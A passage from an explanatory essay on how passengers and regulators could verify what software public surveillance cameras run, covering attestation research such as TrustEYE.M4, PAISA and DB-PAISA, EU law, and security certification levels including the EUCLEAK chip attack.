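The TrustCenter reviews the source code that operators submit, keeps the approved hashes, certifies the cameras' keys and can revoke them. A passenger's phone needs only the TrustCenter's public key to check a camera, so a corrupt TrustCenter could make any camera look harmless.

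A modern version would also need a different hash function. The TPMs of that time used SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An operator that writes its own software could prepare a harmless and a harmful version with matching hashes, then submit only the harmless one for review.

Later work turned from informing passers-by to protecting the images. In *Sensor-level Security and Privacy Protection by embedding Video Content Analysis* (2013), Winkler and Rinner proposed moving privacy protection into the sensor unit. In *TrustEYE.M4* (2014), Winkler, Erdélyi and Rinner built such a unit on a 5 by 5 centimetre board. Only this board receives the raw images. It makes them look like cartoons before passing them to a Linux computer, at 11 frames a second and 320 by 240 pixels.

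*Secure Embedded Visual Sensing in End-User Applications with TrustEYE.M4*, by Winkler and Rinner, describes a home camera based on the same board. The owner holds a phone close to the camera to receive the encryption key, and the camera encrypts its video before uploading it. This protects the household from the cloud company but gives visitors no way to check the camera. Secure boot was still only a recommendation.

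### Cameras that announce themselves

A passenger can point a phone at a camera only if they have noticed it. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik, 2023) describes PAISA, which avoids this problem by having small connected devices announce themselves over Wi-Fi. Each announcement describes the device's sensors and their purpose, and includes the time, the result of a recent software check and a signature. An app on the passenger's phone verifies the announcement and displays it. The announcements can reach up to 100 metres, so the passenger doesn't need to get close to the camera.

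The secure part of a microcontroller with TrustZone-M sends the announcements and controls a timer and the network connection. Malicious software in the ordinary part can't stop or alter the announcements. The secure part checks the ordinary software and reports the result, so the phone doesn't need a list of hashes. The passenger relies on the manufacturer, which installs the keys and the device's description.

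PAISA needs no new hardware on chips that already have TrustZone-M, but devices running it have to make regular announcements and keep their clocks synchronised. Bagayatkar, Kim and Tsudik (2024) point out in *DB-PAISA* that these announcements create unnecessary network traffic and interrupt the device's normal work, even when nobody new is there to receive them. If 40 station cameras each made one announcement every ten seconds, they would send 345,600 a day.

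DB-PAISA avoids most of this by responding only when a phone sends a request. The prototype uses Bluetooth, with a typical indoor range of up to about 40 metres. Anyone may send a request, so an attacker can flood the device, and Bagayatkar and colleagues claim only partial protection against this.

Neither system reliably stops the railway company from relaying a genuine camera's messages to another place, although with DB-PAISA the company would have to relay the request as well as the answer. Neither covers invasive physical attacks or devices that don't take part, so a passenger whose phone receives no announcement can't conclude that no camera is present. The law would have to require every camera to take part, and inspectors would have to look for those that don't.

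### What the law lets people demand

Several European laws in force in late 2026 allow public bodies to inspect a camera, but none of those described here requires the camera to produce a signed report of which model it is running.

Data protection law gives the most direct access. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities such as the CNIL can enter an operator's premises and examine its equipment. Separate rules cover the police. A passenger can ask the railway company what data it holds about them and why, but gets only the company's own answer.

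The EU AI Act regulates systems largely according to their intended purpose. Since February 2025 it has banned most police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for certain serious cases. It classes many other systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk. Authorities can demand documents and data about a high-risk system and, under stricter conditions, its source code. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

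A counting camera that identifies nobody would normally fall outside the high-risk category. If the company secretly loaded face recognition, the camera could move into that more heavily regulated category, but the authorities would have no technical evidence of the change. The Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems cover tampering by unauthorised third parties, not by the camera's owner.

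The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in general. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and most other duties begin in December 2027. Those later duties include providing security updates for a support period, normally at least five years, which would help an authority set the end date of an approval. The Act also requires products to protect their programs against changes "not authorised by the user". At the station, the user is the railway company, so this clause protects the company's control over the camera.

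General EU rules on product safety and compliance allow market surveillance authorities to buy samples and reverse-engineer them. This can reveal a forbidden function in cameras as they are sold, but not what an operator installed later.

National camera laws mostly regulate permission and notice. Belgium requires operators to declare their cameras and put up signs. France's 2023 law on algorithmic video required an official certificate of conformity before the police could use the software. The law calls this certificate an "attestation", but it is a document about the software and contains no signed evidence from the cameras.

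Regulators already demand evidence from other devices whose owners have a reason to cheat. EU law requires taximeters, fuel pumps and shop scales to identify the software that affects their measurements and to keep evidence of any interference. Gambling regulators compare the hash of a slot machine's software with that of the version a laboratory approved. A camera law could combine these rules by requiring each camera to give an inspector a signed report containing the model's hash.

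### What security certificates cover

Such a law would also have to specify how well the camera must resist attacks by its owner. Certification schemes already test security hardware, but many of their levels cover few or no physical attacks.

| Scheme and level | Protection against someone holding the device |
|---|---|
| PSA Certified, level 1 | No attack tests; a laboratory reviews the maker's answers to a questionnaire |
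| PSA Certified, level 2 | Laboratory tests that concentrate on software attacks |
| PSA Certified, level 3 | Tests that include fault injection and measurements of power use or emissions |
| FIPS 140-3, level 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| FIPS 140-3, level 3 | A strong enclosure, with keys erased when someone opens a removable cover |
| FIPS 140-3, level 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, and protection against induced faults |
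| Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.5 | Tests against highly capable attackers; for security chips, these normally include faults, probing and side channels |

PSA Certified is a scheme for connected devices that Arm co-founded, FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria is an international framework. Common Criteria certificates are easy to misread because the advertised number, such as EAL4, describes how thorough the evaluation was, while the AVA_VAN level shows how strong an attacker the testers assumed. EU rules require the highest AVA_VAN level for the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours, since a haulage company has access to the devices and may want to falsify the records. The railway company has similar access to its cameras, so an authority could reasonably ask for the same level.

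Even the highest level does not guarantee a flawless chip. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed how to recover a private key from Infineon security chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions. The attack, called EUCLEAK, required physical access and equipment costing about €11,000. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

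The certificate may also cover only part of the camera. Axis, for example, advertises separate security chips for storing keys, with Common Criteria certificates. Like a TPM, such a chip signs whatever measurements the main processor supplies, so the authority would need a certificate that also covers that processor's boot ROM, its isolation and the path from the sensor to the model.
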